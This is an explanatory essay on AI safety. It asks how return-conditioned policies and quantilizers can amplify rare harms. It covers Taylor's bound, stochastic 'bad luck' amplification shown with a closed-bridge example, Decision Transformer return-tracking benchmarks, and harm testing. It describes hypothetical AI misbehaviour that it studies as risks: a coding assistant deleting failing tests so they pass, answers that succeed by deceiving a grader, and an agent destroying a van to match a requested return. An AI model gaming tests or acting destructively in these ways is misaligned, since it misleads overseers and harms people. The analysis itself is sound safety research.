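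Next, the designer can sort all the episodes in the log by strategy and calculate the average and standard deviation of the return for each strategy. The designer has to sort the episodes by what people did or who was playing, not by how well they turned out. Sorting the gambling log by outcome would group the winning half of the second bet with the sure payment and hide the losses. If the returns roughly follow a bell curve, about 50 episodes per strategy are enough to estimate the standard deviation to within roughly 10 percent. The designer can then put these figures in a table like the one for the steady and erratic strategies and see which strategies a given request would select.

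Where a simulator or a safe test site exists, the designer can also replay episodes from the slice, taking the same actions from the same starting point about 20 times. If the return is similar each time, luck had little to do with it. If it varies widely, the cause is less clear. A good Connect Four player responds to the opponent's moves, so her recorded moves will fail against an opponent who plays differently, even though she would have won again. In such games, a fairer test is to let the original player, or a model of that player, play again from the same position.

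A fourth check uses only the log. Paster and colleagues prove that a policy copying the slice reliably achieves the requested outcome if and only if chance events follow the same actions as often in the slice as in the whole log. The designer can pick events that the agent doesn't control, such as an opponent's blunders or a sudden drop in prices, and compare how often they follow a given action in the slice and in the whole log. In the gambling log, the second bet wins half the time, but in the slice it wins every time. Any such gap is due to luck that the agent will not have when it acts.

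Russo suggests one more measurement, which requires a trained model but no new episodes. For every situation in an episode from the slice, the designer calculates the chi-squared divergence between the conditioned policy and plain imitation, adds up these values over the episode, and averages the totals over all episodes in the slice. To a first approximation, the result equals the relative increase in the chance of meeting the request. A value near zero means that the choices recorded in the log had almost no influence on who met the request. Russo's example is a pair of slot machines that pay 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the time. Conditioning on a win gives a divergence of 0.0001 and closes only 1 percent of the gap to always playing the better machine. A large value does not show that conditioning improved every choice. In the gambling game the divergence is 0.67, because the request for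 1 rules out the first bet, but the policy still takes the second bet as often as people did.

If the checks find that luck played a large part in the returns, the simplest remedy is to request a return that a steady strategy usually earns. The designer can also remove the erratic episodes before training, which increases amplification slightly. In the log that was half steady and half erratic, requesting a return between 40 and 60 makes each matching episode 1.8 times as likely. Removing the erratic half first raises that to 2.1 times, measured against the original log, and leaves the agent only the steady strategy to copy.

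## Working out how much rare harm the request can amplify

Luck can make an agent miss its target and do harmful things far more often than the people in the log did, even when the request matches most of the log and 1/p is close to 1. The 1/p ceiling comes from a theorem about quantilizers, and it applies to a return-conditioned policy only under certain conditions.

### Taylor's bound and why nothing beats it

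Suppose every option has a hidden cost of zero or more. Taylor proved that a quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the reference behaviour. The proof starts from the fact that a quantilizer makes any option at most 1/q times as likely as the reference behaviour does.

*Q*(option) ≤ *P*(option) ÷ q

where *Q* is the quantilizer and *P* the reference behaviour. Multiplying both sides by the option's cost keeps the inequality, because the cost isn't negative. Adding up over all the options gives

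expected cost under *Q* ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under *P*

The designer doesn't need to know what the costs are. It is enough to know that the reference behaviour has a tolerable average.

The guarantee requires costs to be zero or more. Suppose half of the options do 100 points of unseen harm and the other half do 100 points of unseen good, so the reference behaviour has an average cost of zero. A quantilizer with q at one half might keep only the harmful options. Its expected cost would then be 100, which is more than any multiple of the reference average. Carey extends the theorem to this case by assuming that hidden benefits have a ceiling c. This weakens the guarantee by (1/q − 1) × c, which is 100 points in this example.

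Taylor also proved that no other rule does better than the quantilizer in the worst case for the same expected score. Suppose a rule's expected harm can never exceed k times the reference's, whatever harm each option does. Then the rule can't make any option more than k times as likely as the reference does, because all the harm might come from that one option. Given this cap, the rule gets the highest expected score by giving the best option k times its reference probability, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. This is the quantilizer with q = 1/k. A rule with a smaller worst-case factor has to draw on a wider range of options, so its average score is lower unless the extra options are just as good.

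One commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers*, a short introduction to the idea, suggests sampling N actions from the trusted distribution and taking the best, which is simpler than quantilizing and almost as good. With N = 10, this makes the very best actions ten times as likely, as does a quantilizer with q = 0.1, but its choices average the 91st percentile of the distribution, compared with the 95th for the quantilizer. Another commenter asks why the agent should choose at random when it could always take the action at the 95th percentile. Doing so would raise that action's probability to 1. If people take the action once in a million times, the agent would make it a million times as likely, and if it is harmful, the agent would do that harm every time.

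The bound covers a single draw. A third commenter warns that separate draws, such as one for each day of stock trading, can combine into something worse. An agent that is twice as likely as people to sell on any given day is about a million times as likely to sell on twenty days running. The factor is still 2 for harm caused by one day's selling, but it is about a million for harm caused by the whole run.

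### From one draw to a sequence of actions

A return-conditioned policy picks one action at a time and multiplies each action's reference probability by a correction. The correction is the chance of meeting the request after the action, divided by the chance before it. The environment responds to the agent the same way it responded to people, so its probabilities cancel when an episode's probability under the agent is divided by its probability under people. The amplification factor of a whole episode is therefore the product of the corrections.

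Let b₁ be the chance of meeting the request before the first action and a₁ the chance just after it, before the environment has responded. Let b₂ and a₂ be the same for the second action, and so on up to the last action, number H. All these chances assume that people's usual behaviour follows. Then

amplification factor = (a₁/b₁) × (a₂/b₂) × … × (a_H/b_H)

In a deterministic environment, the action determines the response, so the response doesn't change the chance of success. Then a₁ equals b₂, a₂ equals b₃, and so on, and everything cancels except a_H/b₁. The last action determines whether the episode meets the request, so a_H is 1 or 0. If every episode starts in the same way, b₁ is the share p. Each episode in the slice then becomes 1/p times as likely, and every other episode gets probability zero. The policy therefore reproduces the slice, and Taylor's bound holds with q replaced by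 p.

In a stochastic environment the terms no longer cancel, but they can be regrouped.

amplification factor = (1/b₁) × (a₁/b₂) × (a₂/b₃) × … × (a_{H−1}/b_H) × a_H

Each middle ratio is the chance of success just before the environment responded divided by the chance just after. The ratio is below 1 after good luck and above 1 after bad luck. After very bad luck it can be extremely large, and the ceiling of 1/p no longer applies.

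Because the last term, a_H, can never be more than 1, luck that arrives after the final action can't push the factor above 1/b₁. Chance breaks this bound only when the agent can still act on the outcome. In the gambling game, asking for 1 matched half of the log, so the policy took no action more than twice as often as people did, although it often lost money. Similarly, if a grader scores finished essays inconsistently, the designer selects some that were merely lucky, but no essay becomes more than 1/p times as likely.

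The cancellation also requires the policy to take the whole history as input. Suppose half the nurses in a log gave drug A and later drug X, and the other half gave drug B and later drug Y. Drugs A and Y are dangerous together, and no nurse combined them. A network whose input includes the patient's present condition, but not which drug came first, will give X or Y with equal probability, so it will combine A with Y in a quarter of its episodes. Russo points out that the policy needs the full history when the data come from a mixture of people. Paster and colleagues corrected their theorem on this point after Yang and colleagues sent them a counterexample. A network that takes only the last few dozen steps as input has the same weakness in longer episodes.

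### The closed bridge

An invented example shows how far the factor can rise. Drivers deliver parcels to an island over a bridge. The bridge is open nine days out of ten, and on those days every driver delivers 100 parcels whatever they do. When high winds close it, 99 drivers out of 100 go home without delivering anything, and one endangers other people by driving round the barrier and delivers all 100 parcels. A user asks the agent for a return of 100.

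| What happens | Share of the log | Share of the slice | Share under the agent | Agent's factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge open, 100 delivered | 0.9 | 0.9989 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Bridge closed, driver goes home | 0.099 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bridge closed, driver goes round the barrier | 0.001 | 0.0011 | 0.1 | 100 |

The slice holds 0.9 + 0.001 = 0.901 of all episodes, so p = 0.901 and the bound gives a harm rate of 0.001/0.901, or 0.00111. The agent's actual rate is 0.1, because everyone in the log who reached the closed bridge and still delivered 100 had driven round the barrier, so the agent does the same every time it finds the bridge closed.

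The regrouped formula gives the same result. The ceiling 1/b₁ is 1.11. When the bridge is closed, the chance of success falls from 0.901 to 0.01, a factor of 90.1, and 1.11 × 90.1 = 100. When the bridge is open, the chance rises from 0.901 to 1, so the factor is 0.901 and the product is 1.

The request was modest by any ordinary standard, since nine drivers in ten get 100 without trying. The factor depends on how often people met the request *after the bad luck*, which here was one time in 100. It does not depend on how often the bad luck happens. If the bridge closed on one day in 1,000, the agent would still go round the barrier on every such day, at 100 times the rate in the log, although the total harm would be smaller.

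So a nearly deterministic environment is less reassuring than it sounds. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that if the environment departs from its usual response with probability at most ε at each step, the agent's average return falls short of the commanded return by at most

ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

where H is the number of steps, each reward is between 0 and 1, and α is the smallest chance, from any starting situation, that people earn exactly the commanded return. Their proof multiplies the same corrections together and collects an error at each random step. With a small ε, the agent will earn about what the user asked for. But the error *adds* to the probability of a harmful episode, and an addition of 0.001 is a hundredfold increase if the harm used to happen once in 100,000 episodes.

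The amplification from each independent stroke of bad luck multiplies. Suppose a driver has to cross two such bridges, which close independently. People drive round both barriers in one episode out of a million. The agent does so in one out of a hundred, which is 10,000 times as often. The slice still contains 81 percent of the log, so the 1/p ceiling would be 1.23.

### Finding the weak points and capping them

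Reading a sample of the slice won't reliably reveal this problem. One in 901 of its episodes shows a driver going round the barrier, so a random sample of 59 has about a 6 percent chance of including one. Comparing how often chance events occur in the slice and in the whole log works much better, because the bridge is closed in 10 percent of the log's episodes and 0.1 percent of the slice's.

To measure the problem, the designer can take each event that the agent doesn't control and find what share of the logged episodes containing it went on to meet the request. One divided by that share is the most that the policy can multiply the probability of any action at that point. For the closed bridge, the share is one in 100, so the limit is 100. A small log may contain no successes after the event. For example, a log of 1,000 days has about a 37 percent chance of containing no trip round the barrier,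 and the exact conditional policy is then undefined at a closed bridge.

A designer who has two models, one that imitates people and one conditioned on the request, can also limit the amplification directly. At each step, the program divides every possible action's probability under the conditioned model by its probability under the imitation model, and it keeps a running product of these ratios for the actions taken so far. If any possible action would push the product above a chosen limit k, the agent uses the imitation model for that step. No episode can then become more than k times as likely, even in a random environment, and expected hidden cost stays within k times that of the people in the log. This assumes that the imitation model is accurate.

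With k at 2, the agent goes home from the closed bridge as often as people do, and its harm rate returns to 0.001, but it fails to meet the request on about one day in ten. In a deterministic environment with a single start, a cap of 1/p has no effect because the running product can't exceed 1/p.

A quantilizer that chose a complete plan before setting out would also stay within the bound. Suppose 1 percent of drivers always intend to go round the barrier if the bridge is closed. Their plan delivers 100 parcels a day on average, and everyone else's delivers 90. A quantilizer with q = 0.901 picks the reckless plan with probability 0.01/0.901, or 0.0111. The bridge is closed one day in ten, so the harm rate is 0.00111, which equals the theorem's bound.

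Carey applies the theorem to many-step tasks by treating a whole policy as a single option. But the log doesn't record what a driver would have done if the bridge had been closed, so the designer can't rank the plans. Carey's trained quantilizers imitate step by step, so they are vulnerable to the same kind of luck as a return-conditioned policy.

### What Russo's theorem protects

Russo proves that success conditioning is a cautious way to improve a policy, and writes that exact success conditioning "cannot degrade performance or induce dangerous distribution shift". The theorem holds even for the closed bridge, but it concerns the success rate and not hidden cost.

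In each situation, the theorem measures how far a new policy has moved from the reference behaviour by the chi-squared distance. If r is the number of times more likely the new policy makes an action, the distance is the average of (r − 1)² over the actions people take. For the conditioned policy, r − 1 equals

x = *P*(success | situation, action) ÷ *P*(success | situation) − 1

which is how much better or worse than usual the action makes the chance of success, in relative terms. Russo's name for the average of x² in a situation is *action-influence*. It is large when people's choices there make a big difference to the outcome, and zero when they make none.

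By the theorem, success conditioning gives the largest first-order improvement in the success rate among all policies whose total chi-squared distance is at most the total action-influence. Both totals weight each situation by how often it appears in successful episodes. The first-order improvement counts the gain from changing each step on its own, with people's usual behaviour before and after it.

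The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Relative to the old success rate, the first-order improvement of any policy is the weighted sum of (r − 1) × x. That sum can't exceed

√(weighted sum of (r − 1)²) × √(weighted sum of x²)

The limit on distance keeps the first root no larger than the second, so the improvement is at most the weighted sum of x². The conditioned policy has r − 1 = x, so it reaches this maximum. The data determine the limit, whereas in widely used training methods such as TRPO (trust region policy optimization) the designer sets it by hand.

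In every situation, the relative gain in the chance of success from one conditioned step equals the chi-squared distance, which is never negative. Replacing people's steps with conditioned ones, from the last to the first, therefore never lowers the chance of success. At the bridge, it rises from 0.901 to 1.

The distance at the closed bridge itself is huge. The agent raises the probability of going round the barrier from 0.01 to 1, so the chi-squared distance there is

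(1 − 0.01)²/0.01 + (0 − 0.99)²/0.99 = 99

But only one successful episode in 901 passes a closed bridge, so the weighted total is 99/901, or 0.11. If the weights reflected how often the agent finds the bridge closed, the total would be 9.9. Because people rarely succeeded when the bridge was closed, the theorem gives that case almost no weight, and the agent's behaviour changes so much there for the same reason.

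The weighted total can't be used to tell safe from dangerous conditioning here, because a draw from the slice itself, which would multiply the harm by only 1.11, is also at a chi-squared distance of 0.11 from the reference. Limiting the distance separately in every situation would help much more. With a limit of 0.11 at the closed bridge, the agent could go round the barrier on at most 4.3 percent of closed days. Its harm rate would then be at most 0.0043, about four times that of the people in the log.

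The weighted distance still works as Russo's measure of improvement, since the success rate rises by 11 percent. A designer who wants to know about harm should also look at the largest distance in any single situation.

### Text, tools and people

The environment adds no randomness while a language model writes text, so a policy that imitates successful texts step by step reproduces their distribution exactly, and Taylor's bound still holds. If 20 percent of a model's answers to a question meet the criterion, training on those answers makes no answer more than five times as likely.

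The ceiling, however, varies with the prompt, which is a starting situation. For a hard question on which the model meets the criterion only one time in 1,000, the ceiling is 1,000. Answers that succeed by deceiving the grader might be a tiny part of all the data and still make up most of the successes on hard questions. The designer should therefore calculate p for each kind of prompt.

With text, the designer can also avoid step-by-step conditioning. A program can draw complete answers from the trusted model and discard those that don't meet the request, as commenters under *Explained simply quantilizers* recommend for building a quantilizer. If each answer meets the request with probability p, this takes 1/p draws on average. A delivery driver can't do this, because an episode has already happened by the time it turns out to be a failure.

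Outcomes again depend on chance once the model gets a reply from something else, such as the other person in a conversation. Paster and colleagues also treat a task as random if the agent sees only part of the situation. A fact that was fixed from the start acts like a chance event if the agent discovers it partway through.

Suppose a coding assistant is trained on sessions in which programmers try to fix a fault. In most sessions an honest fix works. In a few, the programmer runs the tests and finds that the fault is in a library they can't change. Nearly all then give up, but one in 100 deletes the failing test. An assistant conditioned on "all tests pass" will delete the test every time it reaches this point, for the same reason that the driver goes round the barrier. Each word the assistant writes is still deterministic, but the test output gives it new information to act on.

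### Whether the selection is worth the risk

A large gain in performance could justify a larger factor, but Adam Jermyn argues in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that the gain is not large. Drawing from the best fraction q of options applies only log₂(1/q) bits of selection, where each bit halves the set of options. But it can multiply expected harm by 1/q, and finding such an option by sampling takes about 1/q attempts. Each further bit therefore doubles both the worst-case expected harm and the computation needed.

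How much a bit is worth depends on how scores are distributed. If they follow a bell curve, the returns diminish quickly.

| Fraction kept, q | Bits of selection | Worst-case harm factor | Average gain in score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 1/10 | 3.3 | 10 | 1.8 |
| 1/100 | 6.6 | 100 | 2.7 |
| 1/1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.4 |

Jermyn concludes that a designer would usually do better to train a bigger model for longer. He also worries that the best answers out of a very large sample may come from an unusual source, a risk the ratio doesn't measure. For example, a model asked to write like an excellent biologist might, in its most impressive samples, imitate a deceptive AI pretending to be one. The bound still applies, but a designer who has seen only ordinary samples doesn't know how likely such answers were to begin with.

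A commenter replies that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems that don't imitate anybody, not to make generative models safer. This applies where the training distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering. The commenter expects flaws in the training distribution to matter more than the statistical trade-off, and suggests that training a second model on the filtered samples might avoid the extra computation.

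The reply is convincing for moderate requests. Asking for the better half of the log takes one bit of selection, which at most doubles the harm, and only if all of the harm lies in that half. If harm is unrelated to the score, selection doesn't increase it. Jermyn's argument is much stronger against someone who hopes to get superhuman results from human data.

But both sides of the exchange assume that the agent draws from the slice itself, and the driver at the closed bridge doesn't. Asking for 100 parcels selects 0.901 of the log, which is 0.15 bits of selection, yet it makes driving round the barrier 100 times as likely. An increase that large would normally take 6.6 bits.

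## Training the model and testing whether it delivers what is asked

The 1/p ceiling applies to a policy that reproduces the conditional distribution exactly. A real policy is a neural network trained on a limited log, so it may hardly respond to the requested return, or it may respond with behaviour that appears nowhere in the log.

### From a log to a working policy

The procedure that Chen and colleagues used for the Decision Transformer has five steps.

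1. Collect episodes, each a sequence of situations, actions and rewards.
2. Label every step with the reward still to come. If four apples arrive on Tuesday and six on Friday, the label is 10 on Monday and Tuesday, and 6 from Wednesday to Friday.
3. Cut a stretch out of an episode (30 steps for most Atari games) and feed the network the label, situation and action of each step, in order.
4. Have the network predict each action from what came before it, and adjust the network to reduce its error.
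5. To run the policy, put the commanded return where the label would be, and lower it as rewards come in.

Training only improves the policy's prediction of recorded actions. No training step compares the return the policy achieves with the return the user requests, so the designer has to test separately whether they match.

How the designer measures the error in step 4 also matters for safety. For a fixed menu of actions, such as joystick moves, Chen and colleagues use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the recorded action. The network minimizes this by reproducing the conditional probabilities. For robot joints, where actions are continuous numbers, their network outputs a single action, and the error is its squared distance from the recorded one. The network minimizes this by predicting the average action. If half the episodes in the slice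 pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average action leads straight into it. No episode in the log does that, so the 1/p ceiling doesn't apply, however long the network trains. The designer can avoid this problem by having the network output probabilities for a range of actions and drawing one according to them.

### Commanded against achieved return

The basic test is to run the policy at many commanded returns, with several episodes each, and plot the average achieved return against the commanded one. The plot follows the diagonal if the policy delivers what the user asks for, and is flat if the request makes no difference.

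Chen and colleagues plotted achieved returns against requested returns in 2021 and found a high correlation on every task. The two matched almost perfectly in Pong and with two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Walker. In the Atari game Seaquest, the model sometimes beat the best recorded score when asked for a higher one.

Later tests were less favourable. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (Tanaka, Abe and colleagues, 2024) took the range from the bottom 5 percent to the top 5 percent of recorded returns, rescaled it to 0 to 100, and asked the Decision Transformer for seven evenly spaced returns within it. On this scale, an agent that always returned 50 would be off by 29 on average. The Decision Transformer was off by 20 in Pong, 22 in Breakout, 43 in Seaquest and 184 in Qbert, though the Qbert figure varied widely between training runs.

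With robots, the Decision Transformer's error depended on the data. The standard logs come from D4RL, a public collection of recorded behaviour. A "medium" log comes from one policy that scores about a third as much as an expert, a "medium-replay" log holds an agent's practice episodes up to that level, and a "medium-expert" log mixes medium and expert play equally. For the three robots that Chen and colleagues had plotted, the error was between 7 and 12 on medium-replay logs and between 16 and 37 on medium logs. Their plots used medium-replay logs, which probably explains part of their good result, because practice episodes cover a wide range of returns.

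Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, requested returns across the whole range from a random policy's score (0) to an expert's (100), whatever the log contained. The table gives the root mean squared error for some of their logs. An agent that always returned 50 would again have an error of about 29.

| Log | Decision Transformer | Return-Aligned DT | Q-Align DT | QT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
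| HalfCheetah, medium | 29.2 | 25.2 | 12.4 | 28.1 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 30.9 | 50.2 | 17.8 | 28.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 19.8 | 17.6 | 1.2 | 21.2 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 11.4 | 6.5 | 10.1 | 39.7 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 18.9 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 63.7 |
| Average of all nine logs | 21.4 | 18.6 | 9.0 | 34.2 |

Tanaka and colleagues proposed Return-Aligned DT, and Yang and Zhang proposed Q-Align DT, to make the agent's return match the request more closely. QT, an earlier method, trains the policy towards actions with a high estimated value. It gets a high return whatever the user asks for, so on average it tracks requests worse than an agent that always got a return of 50. An agent that got 110 on every Walker2d episode would have an error of about 67, close to QT's 63.7.

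A method's measured error can depend heavily on which returns are requested. On the HalfCheetah medium-replay log, Return-Aligned DT had an error of 1.8 in Tanaka and colleagues' test and 50.2 in Yang and Zhang's. The two measures differ somewhat, but the main reason for the gap is probably that many of Yang and Zhang's requests lie far above any return in that log. For a user who only wants moderate returns, the relevant error is the one within the range of the data, which an average over all requests can hide.

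### Why the request has so little effect

A transformer processes each item in its input by taking a weighted average of the items before it. Tanaka and colleagues measured these weights in a Decision Transformer trained on practice episodes of a four-legged robot. When the network chose an action, it gave most of the weight to the situations and very little to the return labels. The robot therefore ran at about the same pace whatever return was requested, and by the end of the episode the return requested for the remaining steps had fallen far below zero.

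The repair keeps the return labels out of the main sequence and feeds them in through two added components. One takes a weighted average of the return labels alone, so none of the weight can go to the situations. The other uses the current step's label to rescale and shift the network's internal description of that step's situation and action. On the four-legged robot's practice log, the error fell to 15 percent of the Decision Transformer's with both components, 42 percent with only the averaging one, and 19 percent with only the rescaling one. Over all tasks, the repair reduced the error by 45 percent for robots and 66 percent for Atari games.

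Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* that the network needs only the latest label. Successive labels differ only by the reward received between them, and that reward has no bearing on what comes next if the recorded situations and actions already contain everything relevant. Their design leaves the labels out of the transformer and uses the latest one to rescale its final output. Blocking the older labels in an ordinary Decision Transformer helped only a little, so how the network receives the label seems to matter more than how many labels it receives. However, they mainly compare scores, and a higher score doesn't imply that the agent's return is closer to the one requested.

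A flat line can also be correct, because all the episodes in a medium log come from one policy and their returns may differ mostly through small chance variations. Even the exact conditional distribution would then hardly depend on the requested return, as with Russo's two slot machines that pay out almost equally often. Two checks can tell this case from a badly trained network. First, the designer can shuffle the return labels on held-out episodes and see whether the predictions get worse. If they don't, the network isn't using the labels. Second, the designer can train one plain imitator on the better half of the log and another on the worse half. If the two behave alike, the log contained little for the network to learn from the labels.

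An unresponsive policy is the mildest of these failures for safety, because it only imitates its training data, with an amplification factor of about 1. It therefore behaves in the ordinary way even when the user asks for a quiet agent.

### Requests between and beyond the recorded returns

The training data contain no examples of a return that nobody earned. For a request between two recorded returns, the network produces some blend of the behaviour it learned for each, and for a request above the highest, the result depends on how the network extrapolates. Tanaka and colleagues saw several earlier methods earn the same return whatever the request, and they suspect that the networks had overfitted to the most common returns in the data.

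Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Double Check My Desired Return*, tested this by deleting the best episodes from a log and requesting returns higher than any that remained. The Decision Transformer achieved the requested returns only where the log had plenty of examples. Their method, Doctor, came much closer to the requested returns and continued to do so for some way past the highest return left in the log.

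Doctor adds a *learned value function*, a network that estimates the total future reward after an action. At each step, Doctor draws up to 300 returns from a narrow band around the commanded one, generates an action for each, and takes the action whose estimated value is closest to the commanded return. Pei and colleagues also hide random parts of each episode during training and have the network fill them in, which should help it with rarely recorded returns. On medium logs, the value check reduced the average error from 28.6 to 12.0 for Walker2d, from 26.2 to 16.2 for HalfCheetah, and from 12.9 to 10.4 for Hopper.

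A low return can be harder to match than a high one. In a small maze where reward depends on the agent's distance from a goal, Doctor earned 80.2 when asked for 80, 46.9 when asked for 40, and 37.8 when asked for 10. The agent earns something even if it stands still, so 10 may have been too low to achieve.

Q-Align DT instead uses a learned value function during training. It adds a random amount to the return labels and compares the actions the network proposes with and without the change. If the higher requested return leads to an action with a lower estimated value, it adds a penalty equal to the difference, and otherwise it adds none. Pushing the actions further apart even when their order was right made the Hopper and Walker2d robots collapse.

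The value function has to keep learning alongside the policy. When Yang and Zhang froze it, the error on medium logs rose from 9.2 to 28.0, mostly because of low requests, for which the robot tended to fall over in the first few steps. They suspect this is because episodes can earn low returns in so many ways that the estimated values give little guidance. With the full method, HalfCheetah ran more slowly when asked for less, as a user making moderate requests would want. The method also depends on how well the value function ranks behaviour. The rank correlation between estimated values and actual returns was 0.94 for Hopper but 0.26 in a maze task where the agent gets a reward only at the goal.

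### Whether the repaired agent still copies the log

Return-Aligned DT still trains only to predict recorded actions. If it used cross-entropy and fit the data perfectly, it would reproduce the slice, so the 1/p ceiling would apply in a deterministic environment. Doctor and Q-Align DT have different aims, so this argument doesn't establish that ceiling for them.

Q-Align DT's training requires that a higher request never leads to a worse action. The exact conditional distribution often breaks this rule. In the gambling game, a request for 5 led to a lower average return than a request for 1. A policy that obeys the rule would avoid this, but only by departing from what the people who earned 5 had done. Q-Align DT also departed from the logged behavior on the HalfCheetah medium log. When asked for a high return, it reached 65, which probably no episode in that log earned, while a plain imitator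 reached 43.

Yang and Zhang prove that as the commanded return grows, the policy becomes a maximizer, choosing whichever recorded action has the highest estimated value. They present this as a strength, because the policy behaves sensibly instead of erratically when given an extreme request. But a user who wants a moderate return can get a maximizing agent by misplacing a decimal point.

Doctor's value check can make a rare action much more likely. If only 1 percent of the returns in the band lead to a dangerous action, that action appears at least once among 300 candidates 95 percent of the time. If its estimated value is also the closest to the commanded return, the agent takes it whenever it appears, so its probability rises from 1 percent to 95 percent.

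A value function can also combine parts of different episodes, which researchers call *stitching*. Pei and colleagues estimate values only from recorded actions, but the resulting sequence of actions can still be new. In the nurses' log, for example, a value function based only on the patient's present condition will learn that drug Y works well and recommend it after drug A, the dangerous combination that nobody gave.

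Choosing the action whose value is closest to the request can lead an agent to act destructively. Pei and colleagues justify this rule by assuming that the value function gives the best return still achievable after each action. Suppose a courier could still deliver 100 parcels and the user asked for 50. Driving slowly for an hour might reduce the best achievable total to 90, whereas wrecking the van after 50 parcels would reduce it to exactly 50, so wrecking the van matches the request better. Doctor reduces this danger by considering only actions that its network proposes for nearby requests, so the protection still comes from imitation.

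The most safety-relevant test of Doctor was in a simulated clinic, with a log from a policy that imitates a cautious doctor. Compared with plain imitation, a moderate request (0.4 times the highest recorded return) raised the average return by 22 percent and cut adverse events by 52 percent. An aggressive request (0.8 times) raised the return more, by 65 percent, but cut adverse events less, by 40 percent. The reward in this simulation subtracts as much for an adverse event as it adds for a cure, so the result is no evidence about harms that the reward doesn't count.

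### How learning error breaks the harm bound

Even a policy that only imitates will differ slightly from the exact conditional distribution. Let ε be the *total variation distance* between the two, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of episodes. If no episode costs less than zero, then in a deterministic environment

expected cost of the trained policy ≤ (reference cost ÷ p) + ε × (worst possible cost)

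The first term is the exact harm bound. The second term covers the worst case, where the trained policy has moved ε of its probability from harmless episodes to the most harmful one.

Suppose a catastrophe has a cost of 10⁶ and happens in one reference episode out of a million, so the expected reference cost is 1 per episode. With p = 0.1, the first term is 1/0.1 = 10. An error of ε = 0.01 can add as much as 10,000, a thousand times the first term.

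A small training loss doesn't rule out such an error. The *excess loss* is the amount by which the network's cross-entropy, added up over an episode, exceeds that of a perfect model. It equals the KL divergence between the exact distribution and the trained one, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Pinsker's inequality then gives

ε ≤ √(excess loss ÷ 2)

so an excess loss of 0.0002 nats per episode is already enough to allow an error of 0.01.

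For a rare catastrophe, this overstates the danger. At so small a loss, an error of 0.01 can only come from shifts between common episodes, such as a probability of 51 percent instead of 50. If the network instead moves 0.0002 of its probability to the catastrophe, every other episode becomes 0.02 percent less likely, which raises the loss by about 0.0002 nats. The expected cost is then about 200, and the catastrophe is about 200 times as likely as in the reference behaviour, whereas exact conditioning would allow it to be only 10 times as likely. An expected cost of 10,000 would require an excess loss of about 0.01 nats.

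Both losses are far too small to notice. In an episode of 1,000 steps, 0.01 nats is 0.00001 per step. The designer can't measure the excess loss directly either, because even a perfect model has some loss, and nobody knows how much. The usual output layer for a fixed set of actions never gives any action a probability of exactly zero. If it gives a disastrous action a probability of one millionth at each of 1,000 steps, the agent takes that action in about one episode out of 1,000. If nobody in the log ever took it, the amplification factor is infinite. Removing every action below a small probability before drawing one prevents this error, but also removes some rare actions that people took.

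Russo's paper contains a bound on what imperfect fitting does to the success rate. If the excess loss is Δ, the trained policy's chance of meeting the request differs from that of exact conditioning by at most

√(M × Δ ÷ 2)

M measures how much more often the conditioned policy meets some situation than the successful episodes in the log did. Russo's printed definition inverts this ratio, but the bound fails with the inverted ratio, as the closed bridge example shows. In a deterministic environment M is 1, and an excess loss of 0.0002 nats changes the success rate by at most 0.01.

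M is much larger at the bridge. The bridge was closed in 0.11 percent of the successful episodes, but the agent finds it closed on 10 percent of days, so M is 90. The exact policy always goes round the barrier when the bridge is closed, but suppose the trained network does so on only half of those days. Its success rate falls from 1 to 0.95. The excess loss is only 0.0008 nats, because so few successful episodes pass a closed bridge. With M at 90, the bound allows a change of up to 0.19, which is more than the actual change of 0.05. With the ratio inverted, the bound would be only 0.02, and the actual change would exceed it.

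This learning error happens to make the agent safer. But the loss only weakly constrains the network's behaviour at a closed bridge, so an error that made the agent less safe would be just as hard to detect. The bound covers only the success rate, so it does not limit hidden cost.

### Testing the trained agent for harm

The designer can compare how often the agent does something with how often people in the slice did it. If people began 2 percent of the ten-apple weeks in the log by fetching a ladder and the agent fetches one in 10 percent of its weeks, either training has gone wrong or chance in the environment has pushed the agent into situations that few successful shoppers faced. This comparison works for actions common enough to count.

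The designer can test for rare harms only by running the agent many times and seeing whether any occur. If each run has probability h of causing harm, the chance that n runs are all harmless is (1 − h)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 percent when h is about 3/n, so n harmless runs show, with 95 percent confidence, only that h is below about 3/n.

| Harmless runs | Rate of harm they rule out |
|---|---|
| 30 | above 10 percent |
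| 100 | above 3 percent |
| 1,000 | above 0.3 percent |
| 300,000 | above 0.001 percent |

Yang and Zhang ran 30 episodes for each commanded return, and Tanaka and colleagues ran 100 with each trained robot policy. That is enough to plot commanded against achieved return, but too few to reveal a rare harm. In the catastrophe example, exact conditioning would lead to a catastrophe in one run in 100,000, and the designer would need 300,000 harmless runs to confirm that rate. After 1,000 harmless runs, the expected cost could still be as high as 3,000.

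The test results also apply only to the commanded return and conditions tested. A policy asked for a return of 50 may behave quite differently when asked for 60, so each return that users may request needs its own test runs.

With a simulator, the designer can find rare harms in far fewer runs by starting the agent in situations where the log contains few successes. Ordinary runs would rarely show what the agent does when bad weather, a failed test or a broken machine blocks the usual way of meeting the request. Ten runs that start at a closed bridge would show whether the agent drives round the barrier.

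## Planning toward a target with a model of the world

The designer of an aspiration-based planner writes its decision rule as an ordinary program, so the planner doesn't have to learn the rule from a log. The designer also supplies a model of the world, which covers the situations that can arise, the actions available in each, and the probability and reward of each possible outcome. The agent uses the model to work out which average returns it can achieve, then aims for the one the user asked for.

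Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research leads SatisfIA, the research project on this design. Its members argue in *[Aspiration-based designs] 1. Informal introduction* that people should write a powerful agent's decision rule by hand rather than let it emerge from training, so that they can check it in advance. They also don't assume that a higher return is better. The return may count apples in the kitchen or degrees of warming, and the user asks for a particular amount.

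### A trip to the market

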